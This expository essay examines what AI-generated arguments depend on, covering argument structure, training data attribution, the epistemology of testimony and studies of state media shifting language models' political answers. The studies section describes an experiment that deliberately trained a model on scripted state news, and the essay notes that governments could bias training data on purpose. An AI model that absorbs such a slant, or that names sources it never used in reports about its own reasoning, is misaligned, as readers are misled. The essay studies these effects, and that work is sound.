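# Hidden dependencies in AI-generated arguments and how to make them visible

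## What a generated argument can depend on

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a request, it computes a probability for every *token* (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. When people ask a model for advice or a policy memo, it often produces an argument, meaning a text that gives reasons for a conclusion. Such a *generated argument* can look just like one that a person wrote, but it has different origins. A human author can usually name, if imperfectly, some of the books and conversations behind a paragraph, while a model computes its paragraph from numbers that training fitted to trillions of tokens of other people's text.

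The question "what does this argument depend on?" is ambiguous. It may refer to the premises that the conclusion needs, the documents that support the conclusion, or the documents that caused the model to produce the argument. Telling these apart takes some background on how arguments and model training work.

### The parts of an argument

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin replaced the logician's division into premises and conclusion with six elements. Verheij (2009), in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, explains them through Toulmin's own example, in which a speaker makes the *claim* that a man called Harry is a British subject. A challenger asks "What have you got to go on?", and the speaker answers that Harry was born in Bermuda. Toulmin called this answer the data; *Toulmin's Warrants* (2002) notes that it was later called the *grounds*.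 The challenger can accept the grounds and still ask "How do you get there?" The speaker then gives the *warrant*, which is that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. Because the warrant has exceptions, the claim needs a *qualifier* such as "presumably". The exceptions themselves (Harry's parents were aliens, or he has become an American) are conditions of *rebuttal*. If the challenger doubts the warrant, the speaker has to give *backing* for it, in this case the nationality statutes.

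Suppose the clerk of a small town asks a language model for a memo on traffic in residential streets. The memo reads: "The town should lower its speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h. Research shows that lower speeds reduce deaths and serious injuries among pedestrians. The council may wish to start with the streets around schools, and extend the limit if the first year goes well."

The first sentence is the claim and the second gives the grounds. The proposal for a phased rollout is a qualifier. It lowers the council's commitment and suggests a condition of rebuttal (a bad first year) without specifying what would count as bad. The memo omits the warrant that would connect fewer injuries to a new speed limit, which is that safety matters more than travel time. A councillor who cares more about bus timetables can therefore accept every claim about pedestrians and still vote no.

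It is tempting to treat the warrant as one more fact that the author forgot to write down. On Toulmin's view, as Hitchcock and Verheij (2006), in *Introduction*, summarise it, such links are better understood as licences to infer than as implicit premises. The distinction matters for the memo. One can always patch an argument with a conditional made to measure: "if lower speeds reduce injuries, the town should adopt 30 km/h". That patch is nearly empty. A licence is general, so it applies to other cases too, and there one can test it. If safety simply outranks travel time, the same reasoning supports a limit of 10 km/h, which hardly any council would accept. So the memo must rest on something weaker, perhaps that a large gain in safety outranks a modest loss of time, and then the size of both quantities matters and the memo gives neither. (Philosophers still dispute the point: Hitchcock and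 Verheij describe one reading on which a warrant is just the particular conditional.)

Warrants also differ in what can back them. In Toulmin's examples, a system of classification backs the rule that whales are mammals, and statistics back the rule that Saudi Arabians are Muslims. The memo's warrant is a judgement about what matters more, so further studies of pedestrian injuries would strengthen the memo's grounds but not its warrant.

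### From documents to parameters

A model's *parameters* are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine the probabilities it computes. They begin as random values. In *pretraining*, software runs the model on passages from a very large collection of text and measures how much probability the model assigned to each token that came next. It then adjusts the parameters slightly to make those tokens more probable, and repeats the process with more passages.

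*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one such process from end to end, since the Allen Institute for AI, which leads the project, publishes the training data along with the finished parameters. The base models trained first on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, including crawled web sources and academic PDFs, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and code, and then on 50 or 100 billion tokens meant to accustom them to long inputs.

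*Post-training* covers the later stages of training, which shape how the model answers. The main Olmo 3 models went through three. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on requests paired with answers worth imitating. In direct preference optimization, it trains on pairs of answers to the same request, which makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and a reward, often an automatic check of correctness, determines which kinds of answer become more probable. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) follows the first two stages in its experiments, using 2.1 million examples for the first and 150 thousand pairs for the second, far less data than in pretraining. Developers vary these stages. Among the models that *Represented but misread* (2026) compares, Apertus 1.5 went through reinforcement learning before preference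 optimization, and two versions of Olmo 3, one for explicit reasoning and one for conversation, were trained from the same base model.

Either stage could have influenced the memo. The finding about pedestrians presumably comes from pretraining text. The phased rollout might too, since planning documents often propose trials, or it might come from post-training on answers that raters liked for their moderation. It is impossible to tell which from the memo's wording. The stages can also overlap. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, deliberately mixed instruction data and reasoning traces into the middle phase of base training.

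Training does not record which sources a generated sentence depends on. If the pretraining text included a road-safety institute's report on pedestrian deaths, training on that report changed a great many parameters very slightly. The same parameters had already changed in training on recipes and court judgments, and they changed again with all the text that came later. A model with 7 billion parameters and 5.9 trillion tokens of training text has more than 800 tokens for each parameter, so it cannot hold a full copy of the text, let alone one with labels. Models do reproduce some passages word for word, but without any record of where they came from. *Tracing the Data Trail*, a survey of the field by Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), notes that parameters do not link back to the training data by default. A developer can keep the whole collection, which gives an investigator a list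 of candidate sources but does not show which of them influenced a given sentence.

### Documents fetched at answer time

Many systems now add *retrieval*, which means that the system searches the web or a set of files before the model answers and adds what it finds to the model's input, along with the user's request. Pang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Sourcing*, write the probability of an output *y* as P(*y* | *x*, *E*, *M*, *T*, *θ*), where *x* is the request, *E* the external material, *M* the model, *T* the training data and *θ* the parameters. *T* affects the output only through *θ*, and training is over before the clerk types a request. *E* is a short list of texts that the system holds while the model produces the answer, and these texts don't change the parameters.

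The system can therefore keep an exact record of *E*. Creative Commons' *Attribution in the Age of AI* (2026), by Jack Hardinges and Irina Bejan, describes how Anthropic's Claude does this. The system splits the retrieved material into chunks, gives each chunk an identifier, and turns the identifiers the model cites into clickable footnotes. Such a record helps readers only if the product displays it. Hardinges and Bejan cite a study led by the AI Disclosures Project, which found no attribution in more than 30% of responses from leading search-enabled models.

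Suppose the system fetched a review by a national transport agency before it produced the speed-limit memo. Its log would then contain the review, and a footnote could cite it. An engineer could also remove the review from the request and run the model again, whereas removing a document from the training data would require retraining the model. But the log lists what the system fetched, which may differ from what the answer relied on. The sentence beginning "Research shows" might have been the same without any search. More generally, Creative Commons points out that a system may draw on many sources, in training and when answering, and list only one as corroboration.

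### The kinds of dependence

*Training data attribution* means any method that links a model's output to the training data behind it. "Attribution" can also mean finding citations that verify an output. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls the first kind contributive and the second corroborative, but describing what a generated argument can depend on takes more than these two categories.

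An **unstated premise** is something the argument needs but the text omits. A reader can look for one without access to the model or its data, because the dependence is between the conclusion and its reasons. The memo has at least three. One is the warrant about safety and travel time. Two others are the factual assumptions that findings from elsewhere apply to this town and that drivers will slow down when the signs change.

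A **match** is a resemblance in wording or content between an output and a training document, whether or not the document influenced the output. Worledge and colleagues define the strictest version, exact match, as a function that equals 1 if the chosen stretch of output occurs word for word in the source, and 0 otherwise. The memo's second sentence might match a hundred road-safety leaflets, or a motorists' newsletter that quotes the sentence to dispute it.

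A document offers **support** for a claim if it gives a reader good reason to believe the claim, whether or not the document played any part in producing it. A careful before-and-after study of streets with a 30 km/h limit would support the memo's second sentence, and the disputing newsletter would not. Worledge and colleagues point out that support therefore does not depend on the model, so the same documents would support the sentence if another model or the clerk had written it.

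**Influence** is the change in a model's output that would follow from a stated change in its training data. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that a question about influence is incomplete until someone specifies the behaviour to measure, the change to make to the data, and the training process that turns the changed data into a changed model. For the memo, one could measure the probability of the second sentence, remove the institute's report, and train again from the start. Measuring whether the memo still recommends 30 km/h, or giving the report extra weight instead of removing it, would answer a different question. In a small image classifier where Li and colleagues could compute the answers exactly, changing the specification could change the ranking of training examples.

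A source may change the probability of a model's wording without changing the meaning. Worledge and colleagues imagine a model that gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometers. If it would have answered "3,475,000 meters" without a certain source, the source made no difference to the content, but it did if the answer would have been "at least 3,000 kilometers". Similarly, a document might make the phrase "research shows" more likely to appear in the memo without affecting the recommendation. Retraining a large model for every such question costs too much, so researchers estimate influence instead, for instance with formulas called *influence functions*.

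**Pattern-level dependence** is dependence on a regularity spread over many documents, none of which matters much alone. The memo has a familiar structure, with a recommendation, an appeal to research and then a trial period. If ten thousand planning documents share that structure, removing one would very probably leave the memo unchanged, but removing all of them might change it. The warrant could have a similar origin if public writing about roads treats a death as worse than a delay so routinely that no single text accounts for the pattern.

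A **self-report** is a model's statement about its sources or reasons, whether in a citation, in reasoning text or in reply to a direct question. If the clerk asks what the memo rests on, the model may name the institute's report. Without retrieval, it generates that reply the same way it generated the memo, token by token from its parameters, and consults no record. The report it names may have influenced the memo, may only support it, or may not exist. Self-reports can at least be tested when the material is part of the request. In *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), models end each answer with a line that begins "RELIED ON", and the experimenters check that line against a measurement of whether the answer depended on the passage, tool result or suggestion the model received.

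**Shared origin** is a common cause that makes several arguments agree, so that together they provide less evidence than the same number of independent arguments would. Suppose the clerk sends the same request to a second company's model and gets the same recommendation. If both models learned from much the same web pages, the second memo adds little evidence, unlike a memo from an independent adviser. It may add even less if one model trained on text that the other generated. Hohensinner and colleagues list the spread of biases from model to model among the risks of training one model on another's output.

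### How the kinds come apart

In easy cases, these relations all hold. For example, a model quotes a well-known report, the report supports the quotation, and without the report the model would have written something else. But any of them can hold without the others, so evidence for one is weak evidence for the rest.

A training document can contain the same text as a model's output without having influenced it. If the institute's leaflet contains the memo's second sentence verbatim, but so do five hundred other documents, a model trained without the leaflet would very probably produce the same memo. Matches are easiest to find for common phrases, but any single document containing a common phrase is also the least likely to have affected the output.

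A passage can influence a model's answer without supporting it, which is less intuitive but has been measured. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) pretrained a model with 8 billion parameters on 365 million passages of web text, about 160 billion tokens. They then searched all the passages for the sources of 5,415 simple facts, such as the country in which Carleton College lies. One search used BM25, a standard keyword ranking that does not use the model. Another used their own method, TrackStar, which estimates from the model's gradients how much each passage affects the answer.

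BM25 was better at finding passages that contain the fact. It placed one among its top ten for 84.5% of the facts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. But TrackStar's passages had more effect on the model. When the researchers gave the finished model one extra training step on each retrieved passage, the probability of the correct answer rose by an average of 2.11% for TrackStar's passages and 0.83% for BM25's. In a smaller search over Wikipedia sentences, those that the dataset marks as containing the fact raised the probability less (0.52%) than the ones TrackStar picked (0.90%).

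Many of the influential passages did not contain the fact, but some were about related subjects. For the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the most influential passage was about another man named Alemayehu. For the home country of the Munich Symphony Orchestra, it was a recording note about an orchestra from Amsterdam. Chang and colleagues suggest that when the model lacks the specific fact, it may rely on associations, such as the one between names and nationalities.

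The experiment is limited evidence about arguments. It estimates a passage's influence using an extra step at the end of training, which differs from removing the passage before training begins. The gap between influential and fact-stating passages also narrowed as models grew and trained for longer, though it had not closed at 8 billion parameters. A one-line fact is also a favourable case, because a passage can simply contain it. "Research shows that lower speeds reduce deaths" is vaguer, and the texts that most influenced a model to produce that sentence might include press releases about diet or sleep.

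Finally, evidence can support a claim without having been in the model's training data. A hospital could publish a study of local pedestrian injuries the week after the clerk received the memo. The study could not have influenced the memo, but it would support the second sentence as well as any older study. It would help a reader judge whether that sentence is true, but not explain why the model produced it. It also would not give the reader a reason to rank safety above travel time.

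## Why the origin of an argument matters to its reader

A councillor who receives the speed-limit memo could decline to ask where it came from and look only at its reasons. Good reasons stay good whoever typed them, and no origin improves bad ones. The case for asking anyway runs as follows:

1. No reader can check every step of an argument, so readers take some steps on trust.
2. Whether that trust is justified depends on the process that produced the statements.
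3. For a generated argument, that process depends partly on the model's training data.
4. So facts about origin, including training data, give the reader reason to trust the argument more or less.

The first premise is hard to deny. Accepting the second risks committing a fallacy that many university teachers warn their students about, and the third still allows a reader to judge a model by its record instead.

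### Why readers take steps on trust

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, begins with things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburetor needs rebuilding. He can imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs but not for all of them, and for some he may lack the ability as well as the time. Specialists are in much the same position. Hardwig describes a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and one group then spent about 60 more person-years analysing a third of it. He notes that many of the authors would not know how a given number in their own paper was produced.

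According to Hardwig, a reader can still rationally believe such a result if she has good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons to believe it. But her reasons add nothing to the evidence for the result, and the chain of trust has to end with someone who has that evidence. On the memo's claim that research shows lower speeds reduce deaths and serious injuries, the councillor trusts the clerk, who trusts the model. The model has never counted injuries, so a sound chain must continue through the training text, or through a document fetched at answer time, to someone who has.

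A footnote would give the councillor limited help because, as Hardwig points out, most footnotes that cite references are also appeals to authority. She could read the cited study, but then she would be trusting the people who collected its data. The first premise does not apply to some arguments. A reader can check all of a three-line deduction if she already accepts its assumptions, but few arguments about policy are like that.

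### The genetic fallacy

The *genetic fallacy* is the mistake of judging a belief or an argument by its origin. *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement, 2002) explains that this is a mistake because an argument's validity and soundness don't depend on who made it. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Klement imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study showed that voters would otherwise reject her. Her motive doesn't make the position wrong, just as her courage wouldn't make it right if it had instead cost her campaign contributions. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* gives the example of a suggestion that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if they did, a critic of Marx would still have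 to find flaws in his reasons.

An unreliable source also doesn't make a statement probably false. Klement's example is the magic eight-ball, a toy that gives haphazard answers to yes-or-no questions and is therefore right about half the time. A statement's origin is evidence that it is false only if the process that produced it is "anti-reliable", meaning that it produces false beliefs much more often than true ones, and such processes are rare. Even if every word of the memo came from a cycling lobby's leaflets, lower speeds would have the same effect on pedestrians. A councillor who concludes that the memo is wrong because a language model wrote it commits the fallacy.

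All of this is correct, but it concerns whether the argument is sound. The councillor cannot inspect all of the argument, yet she has to decide whether to believe it is sound, and its origin is ordinary evidence for that decision. Klement accepts that the inference from "a highly reliable process produced this belief" to "this belief is true" is inductively strong. He extends this to arguments, since some ways of arriving at an argument may yield sound ones more often than others. *The Genetic Fallacy*, a short essay, gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. People who cannot evaluate the tree of possible games trust the move it recommends because they understand the code that searches the tree.

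### How origin can weaken an argument without refuting it

Much good reasoning is *defeasible*, meaning that further information can make it reasonable to withdraw the conclusion while keeping all the premises. Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, calls such information a *defeater* and distinguishes two kinds. Someone who has seen only white swans concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, then tells her that some are not. His report is a *rebutting* defeater, because it is a reason to deny her conclusion. Simon, whom she trusts, then tells her that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark is an *undercutting* defeater, because it is a reason to doubt the inference from "Herbert said so" to "it is so". It is not a reason to think Herbert's statement is false, since even an incompetent ornithologist may be right by accident.

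(Toulmin, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* places in the history of the same idea, used "rebuttal" for both. Harry's American citizenship would rebut the claim that he is a British subject, while his parents' being aliens would only undercut the step from his birthplace.)

McGrath (2021), in *Undercutting Defeat*, gives a case closer to the memo. A reader sees a Buzzfeed story that an official persuaded someone to lie under oath. If two newspapers independently report that he did not, their reports rebut the story. If the reader discovers instead that Buzzfeed relied on a single anonymous source with personal interests at stake, the discovery undercuts it. Information about the memo's origin usually works like that discovery. If the councillor learns that most of the model's training text on road safety came from one campaign group, she loses some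 of the reason the memo gave her to think lower speeds help, but gains no reason to think they don't. If she had no other reason to think they help, she should move back towards the view she held before reading the memo.

In *Undercutting Defeat & Edgington's Burglar*, Sturgeon raises a complication with the case of a milk taster who relies on smell but believes it plays no part in her judgement. Someone she trusts tells her that her sense of smell is unreliable. Sturgeon argues that she may rationally go on believing that the milk is fine, and that undercutting depends on what people take their beliefs to rest on. McGrath answers that this is a separate, "higher-order" kind of defeat, a reason to think that one's belief has an unreliable basis. Where a belief rests on inference, McGrath holds, undercutting works roughly as Pollock described. A councillor who thinks she weighed the memo on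 its merits, but who took "research shows" on trust, resembles the milk taster. Whichever philosopher is right, learning that the sentence is unreliable will not change her mind about the speed limit until she notices how much she relied on it.

### Whether a track record is enough

Philosophers disagree about how much a hearer must know about a source before believing it. Gelfert's *Testimony* (2018) notes that most of them accept that people learn a great deal from what others tell them, but argue over how and when. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out the main positions. *Reductionists* hold that the hearer needs positive reasons, not ultimately based on other testimony, to think the speaker's testimony reliable. *Non-reductionists* let the hearer presume that the testimony is true. On both views, the hearer is not justified in believing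 the testimony if they have a reason to doubt it (a "defeater") that nothing else defeats. Facts about origin therefore matter on either view, because a reductionist needs favourable ones and even a non-reductionist has to heed unfavourable ones.

The presumption is harder to extend to a language model. Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century philosopher to whom the Encyclopedia traces non-reductionism, appealed to natural human dispositions to tell the truth and to sense when a speaker can't be trusted. Generated text is closer to a case that critics use against him, in which someone finds a notebook dropped by aliens. It contains what looks like an English report that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no reason to believe or doubt the report.

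Users of a language model have more evidence than the finder, because they can check the model's past answers. A reader might therefore know that a model is reliable without knowing what it was trained on, just as one can trust a chess program because it wins. This is a serious problem for the inference from "the process matters" to "the training data matter".

A reader who relies on a model's record has to decide which past answers count. Critics of the view that testimony is reliable in general point out that friends are good authorities on their own taste in music but often poor ones on politics. A model's good record on capital cities is similarly weak evidence about its advice on roads. Klement mentions that theories tying justification to reliable processes have a related problem, because someone has to decide how narrowly to describe the process. The model's answers may have one success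 rate overall, another for small towns, and a third when the clerk has hinted at what the council wants to hear. Policy arguments seldom have a scored record at any of these levels, since nobody finds out quickly whether the advice was good. The training data are then some of the little evidence available. When a record does exist, they can help a reader judge whether it applies to another subject.

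The memo's warrant, that a large gain in safety outranks a modest loss of time, needs separate treatment because it is a moral claim. The Encyclopedia observes that a friend's word can justify believing that a taco truck is open, but it is far less clear whether a friend's word can justify believing that eating the meat is wrong. If moral testimony is weak in this way, the councillor would still need to think about the warrant herself, even if its source were perfectly reliable.

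### A proof that a machine has checked

How much an argument's origin matters depends on the argument. At one extreme, suppose a model writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, and a proof checker (a program that accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules) accepts every line. As Pollock notes, one cannot deny the conclusion of a deductive argument without denying a premise, so an undercutting defeater cannot apply to any step. The proof would be just as good whatever the model had been trained on.

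The reader of a proof still has to trust something. Klement imagines finishing an intricate proof of a surprising theorem and reassuring himself that he seldom makes mistakes. Stress or pressure to publish would undercut that reassurance, but not the proof itself. If a proof is machine-checked, the reader relies on the checker instead of the mathematician's care. The reader also relies on the formal statement matching its English summary, and if the model wrote both, a person should compare them. Neither relying on the checker nor comparing the statements requires knowing what the model was trained on.

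### An empirical claim without a source

The memo's sentence about pedestrians is at the other extreme. It names no study, so the councillor has no steps to check. Almost her only reason to believe it is her assumption that it is based on something reliable.

This assumption is open to a *debunking argument*. Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, gives the example of a reader who believes a book about events on a distant planet until he learns that its author wrote it as fiction and had no information about any such planet. Debunking arguments have an explanatory premise, that the facts do not explain the belief, and an epistemic premise, that a belief without such an explanation is no longer justified. They do not show that the belief is false. For the memo, the explanatory premise would be that the sentence appears because writers of planning documents habitually add "research shows"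 after a recommendation, whatever the research found.

One reply is that the facts still explain the memo's sentence. Fewer pedestrians died, researchers counted the deaths and wrote reports, and training on those reports made the sentence probable. Klement points out that people often argue this way, inferring that a belief is true because its truth best explains why it exists, and that a critic may answer with a better explanation. The two explanations of the memo's sentence make different predictions about whether the model would still have produced it if the studies had found no effect. Korman calls beliefs *insensitive* when people would have held them even if the facts had been different. An experimenter cannot change the facts about pedestrians, but could change the reports in the training data and see whether the model still produces the sentence.

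Another reply is to look for independent evidence without disputing the explanation. Korman imagines a teacher whose roster shows that all 30 students in a class are called Sam. This would be a massive coincidence, but the roster is good evidence that it happened. Likewise, if the councillor reads a sound study of pedestrian injuries, she can believe the sentence without caring why the model produced it. For a single claim, this often takes less work than tracing where the claim came from.

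The causal history of a claim does not by itself settle whether to accept it. Guzmán (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Evolutionary Debunking*, criticises attempts to derive such a verdict from a causal history "without adequate philosophical bridges". For the memo, the missing bridge would be a reason to think that the history made the sentence insensitive to the truth or unreliable. Finding a document that influenced the sentence would not be enough, since such a document need not support it.

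### True premises, chosen one-sidedly

Suppose the memo listed six towns that lowered their limits and then had fewer injuries, with correct figures for each. The councillor could call all six and find no error. She would not know that twenty towns had tried the lower limit and that the memo left out the other fourteen.

How far the list should move her depends on how the writer chose the six towns. Suppose injuries fall either in 80% of towns that lower the limit or in only 50%, as they might by chance, and that one town's result does not affect another's. If the writer picked six of the twenty towns blindly and all six turned out to be successes, that result is (0.8/0.5)⁶, or about 17, times as probable if the rate is 80% as if it is 50%, so the list is strong evidence for the higher rate. If the writer went looking for six successes, the list shows only that the twenty towns include at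 least six. The probability of that is nearly 100% at the higher rate and about 98% at the lower, a ratio of roughly 1.02, so the list is almost no evidence for the higher rate, even though all six sentences are still true.

Sturgeon describes a case with the same structure. A pollster asks 1,000 randomly chosen Texans how they will vote, and 87% answer "Republican". She infers that roughly 87% of Texans will vote Republican, then learns that the respondents chose their answers by flipping coins. It is still true that 87% gave that answer, but their answers no longer support the generalisation. One-sided selection also undercuts the inference from premises to conclusion without making any premise false, so checking the premises one at a time does not reveal it.

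This selection can happen without anyone intending it. Towns where injuries fell may issue press releases while towns where nothing changed publish nothing, so a model trained on web pages would learn mostly about successes. A government could also bias the training data deliberately by filling the web with its own coverage. Post-training may then favour confident examples, and the clerk may have asked for reasons to lower the limit. To detect any of this, the councillor needs to know what the memo left out. The training data or the retrieval log could show that the model had access to information about the other fourteen towns. If the collected text never mentioned them, the councillor would need a source outside it. A second model trained on the same pages might repeat the omission.

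### Human authors have hidden influences too

A traffic engineer who wrote the same memo might have come to rank safety above speed because of a teacher or a friend's accident, and might not remember a single study. Klement remarks that the causes of most of our beliefs are opaque even to us. *Rational Humility and Other Epistemic Killjoys* (2010) asks whether we should worry when we discover that our background influenced a belief, and tries to identify which kind of influence is evidence of error. Whether the author is an engineer or a model, the councillor should treat a hidden influence as a defect only if she has some reason to think it leads away from the truth.

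The reader is also in the same position in both cases. Hardwig observes that facts about a speaker's bias or bad faith matter more to a layman than to the speaker's peers, who can test the argument themselves. Whoever wrote the memo, another traffic engineer would need to know less about its origin than the councillor does.

The practical differences between the engineer and the model are larger. If the engineer counted the injuries herself, the chain of trust can end with her. Hardwig lists reasons for refusing to defer to an expert, such as a stake in the outcome or a wish to protect colleagues, and a councillor can look into these by asking who employs the engineer. Asking who owns the model would reveal something about the developer's interests, but very little about which road-safety documents were in the training data. An error in that data can also spread further than an engineer's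 error, because one model may write memos for thousands of clerks, while one engineer advises a few towns.

In one respect, though, the model is easier to investigate than the engineer. While nobody can repeat her upbringing without her teacher, a developer who has kept the training data can, at considerable cost, retrain the model without the cycling lobby's leaflets and ask it for the memo again.

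## Dependence on patterns spread across the training data

Retraining a model without the cycling lobby's leaflets would show whether those leaflets mattered, but it would not show where the model got a habit that thousands of unrelated authors share. Suppose 10,000 planning documents in the training text propose a trial period, and 60% of the model's memos on speed limits propose one too. Suppose the share would be 20% without those documents. Together they account for 40 percentage points, an average of 0.004 points each. If an experimenter removed one document, retrained the model, and compared 10,000 memos from each version, the two measured shares would typically differ by about 0.7 points by chance alone, which would hide the effect of the missing document.

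The documents may not contribute equally. If a few hundred are enough to teach the habit, removing any thousand of them makes almost no difference. Influence functions can estimate effects too small to measure by retraining, but here they would give thousands of documents nearly equal scores. A pattern can also consist of what is missing from the data, such as reports from towns where the lower limit changed nothing.

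To find a pattern spread across the training data, an investigator has to study the documents as a group. Finding the pattern shows only that the model could have learned it. To show that it changed the output, the investigator has to train one model on texts that contain the pattern and another on texts that lack it but are otherwise alike in topic and length.

### State media in the training text

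*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies of whether governments that control their media also shift the answers of models that learn from the web. Five of the studies concern China, where the researchers could trace individual newspaper articles to government scripts. They collected 530,694 such articles and added 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought and carries officially approved news. They call the combined set state-coordinated media.

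They first looked for this text in the roughly 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset built from web crawls. They compared documents using a similarity score that is 0 when two documents share no five-word sequence and 1 when they contain the same sequences in the same proportions. They counted a score of at least 0.2 as a match, to allow for the advertisements and menus on a web page. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the match rate was between 3.28% and 23.98%, depending on the keyword. For pages about soccer and the weather, it was close to the overall rate.

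The matched documents outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1. That ratio somewhat overstates the state's presence, because it compares copied wording from anywhere on the web with the pages of a single site. When the researchers measured both by shared wording, the ratio was 12 to 1. For tracing, it matters more that only 12% of the matched documents came from a known government or news site. The wording had spread to other pages, so a reader with a complete list of the web addresses in the training data would miss most of it.

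Companies rarely publish their training data, so the next study tested commercial models for memorised phrases. The researchers selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguish state-coordinated media from other Chinese web text, gave each model the first ten words, and checked whether it produced nearly the same ending. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for a comparison set of common web phrases. Their training data therefore probably included the state's wording. But a model can complete a slogan without expressing the same view in other answers, so this study does not show any effect on opinions.

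The pretraining experiment does test for an effect. It used Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) that had seen very little Chinese text. The researchers continued its pretraining separately on three Chinese collections:

- news that the government had scripted;
- unscripted but still state-controlled news, similar to the scripted articles in topic, year and length;
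- other CulturaX pages of similar length, without state-coordinated text.

The researchers saved a version of the model after every 6,400 scripted articles, up to 64,000, and gave each version the same English instruction training so that it could answer questions. They then asked 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from a Llama 2 that had received only the instruction training. The version trained on 6,400 articles won almost 80% of these comparisons, whereas it would have won half if the articles had no effect.

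The original model answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and described the country's socialist system as a form of democracy. Training on any of the three collections made the answers more favourable to the government, but the scripted news had the largest effect. Since the unscripted news covered similar events in the same years, the topic alone cannot explain the difference. The effect also appeared in answers to questions in other languages, most strongly in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens with the simplified Chinese of the training text.

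This is causal evidence that a body of text can change a model's stance. The researchers did not remove articles one at a time, so we don't know how evenly the effect was spread among them. The win rate also measures how often an answer became more favourable, not by how much. The scripted news came at the end of pretraining, when examples tend to have more effect on the finished model, whereas a commercial model would be trained on such text mixed in with everything else. Waight and colleagues therefore present the experiment as showing a plausible mechanism, not what happened inside any company's model.

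### From the experiment to commercial models

If commercial models have learned from Chinese state media, they should answer the same political question more favourably in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 in a study whose design they had registered in advance. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers, translated into one language so that they could not tell which answer came from which prompt. They chose the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable 75.3% of the time on 70 questions about China, and 52.8% of the time on 191 questions about other subjects, which is no different from guessing.

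Language models judged answers to 828 questions about six countries. On questions about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. A check against human labels changed these estimates little. The pattern also held for questions from real users, 822 from ChatGPT logs and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites. In a sample of political requests from the ChatGPT logs, half asked for text to use in school essays or work tasks, similar to the clerk's request for a memo.

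These audits are also experiments, but they vary the language of the question. They show that asking in Chinese causes a more favourable answer, but not why. Ordinary Chinese writing may be more favourable to China than English writing is, and in the pretraining experiment even the CulturaX pages without state-coordinated text moved the model in that direction. Some of the gap could therefore exist without any scripted news.

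The last study is correlational. It covers 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language, so that one government's media policy can dominate the text in that language. The researchers asked four models 4,941 questions, about 134 per country, in English and in the national language. The lower a country ranked in the World Press Freedom Index, the more the models' answers in its own language tended to favour those in power, compared with their answers in English. For the countries with the freest media, the answers were similar in both languages or slightly less favourable in the national language.

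Countries with controlled media differ from others in many ways besides media control, including how much their citizens publish online and what they sincerely think of their leaders. The study cannot separate all of these factors. It does rule out the explanation that some languages make every answer sound warmer, because the trend did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages. The case that state media influences models' answers rests on the studies taken together. State media text is in the training data, models have memorised some of it, adding it to one model's training changed that model's stance, and commercial models' answers differ in the expected direction.

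Companies had essentially retired the paper's models during almost a year and a half of review, the researchers explain in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. The researchers therefore reran the studies for a companion website. One of its pages, *Model Audit*, compares nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the same 828 questions. All nine answered more favourably about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The relationship with press freedom also held, and *Memorization Evidence* reports that newer and larger models complete more of the memorised phrases.

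The rerun treats refusals differently from the original. The paper sent them to the judge, where they usually lost, while the website drops any question that a model refused in either language. *Cross-National Audit* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions about the 37 countries and GPT-5.5 only 2.5%, so the two models' scores on the website are based on rather different sets of questions.

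Sources other than state media could have this effect too. Waight and colleagues expect the most influence from institutions that publish a great deal, phrase their key ideas consistently, and write in a language with few other sources. They found signs of the same effect in a small study of public-health advice on vaccine schedules. A national road-safety agency might also fit that description. If its leaflets are accurate, depending on their shared message improves the model.

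### Patterns of form

Patterns of form can be harder to notice than political slogans. A reader can miss one even with every document open, because each sentence is ordinary and only the pattern's frequency is unusual. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) looked for such patterns in grammar by replacing each word with its part of speech. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" both become determiner, adjective, noun, preposition, determiner, adjective, noun. They call a sequence that recurs often enough in a body of text a *syntactic template*.

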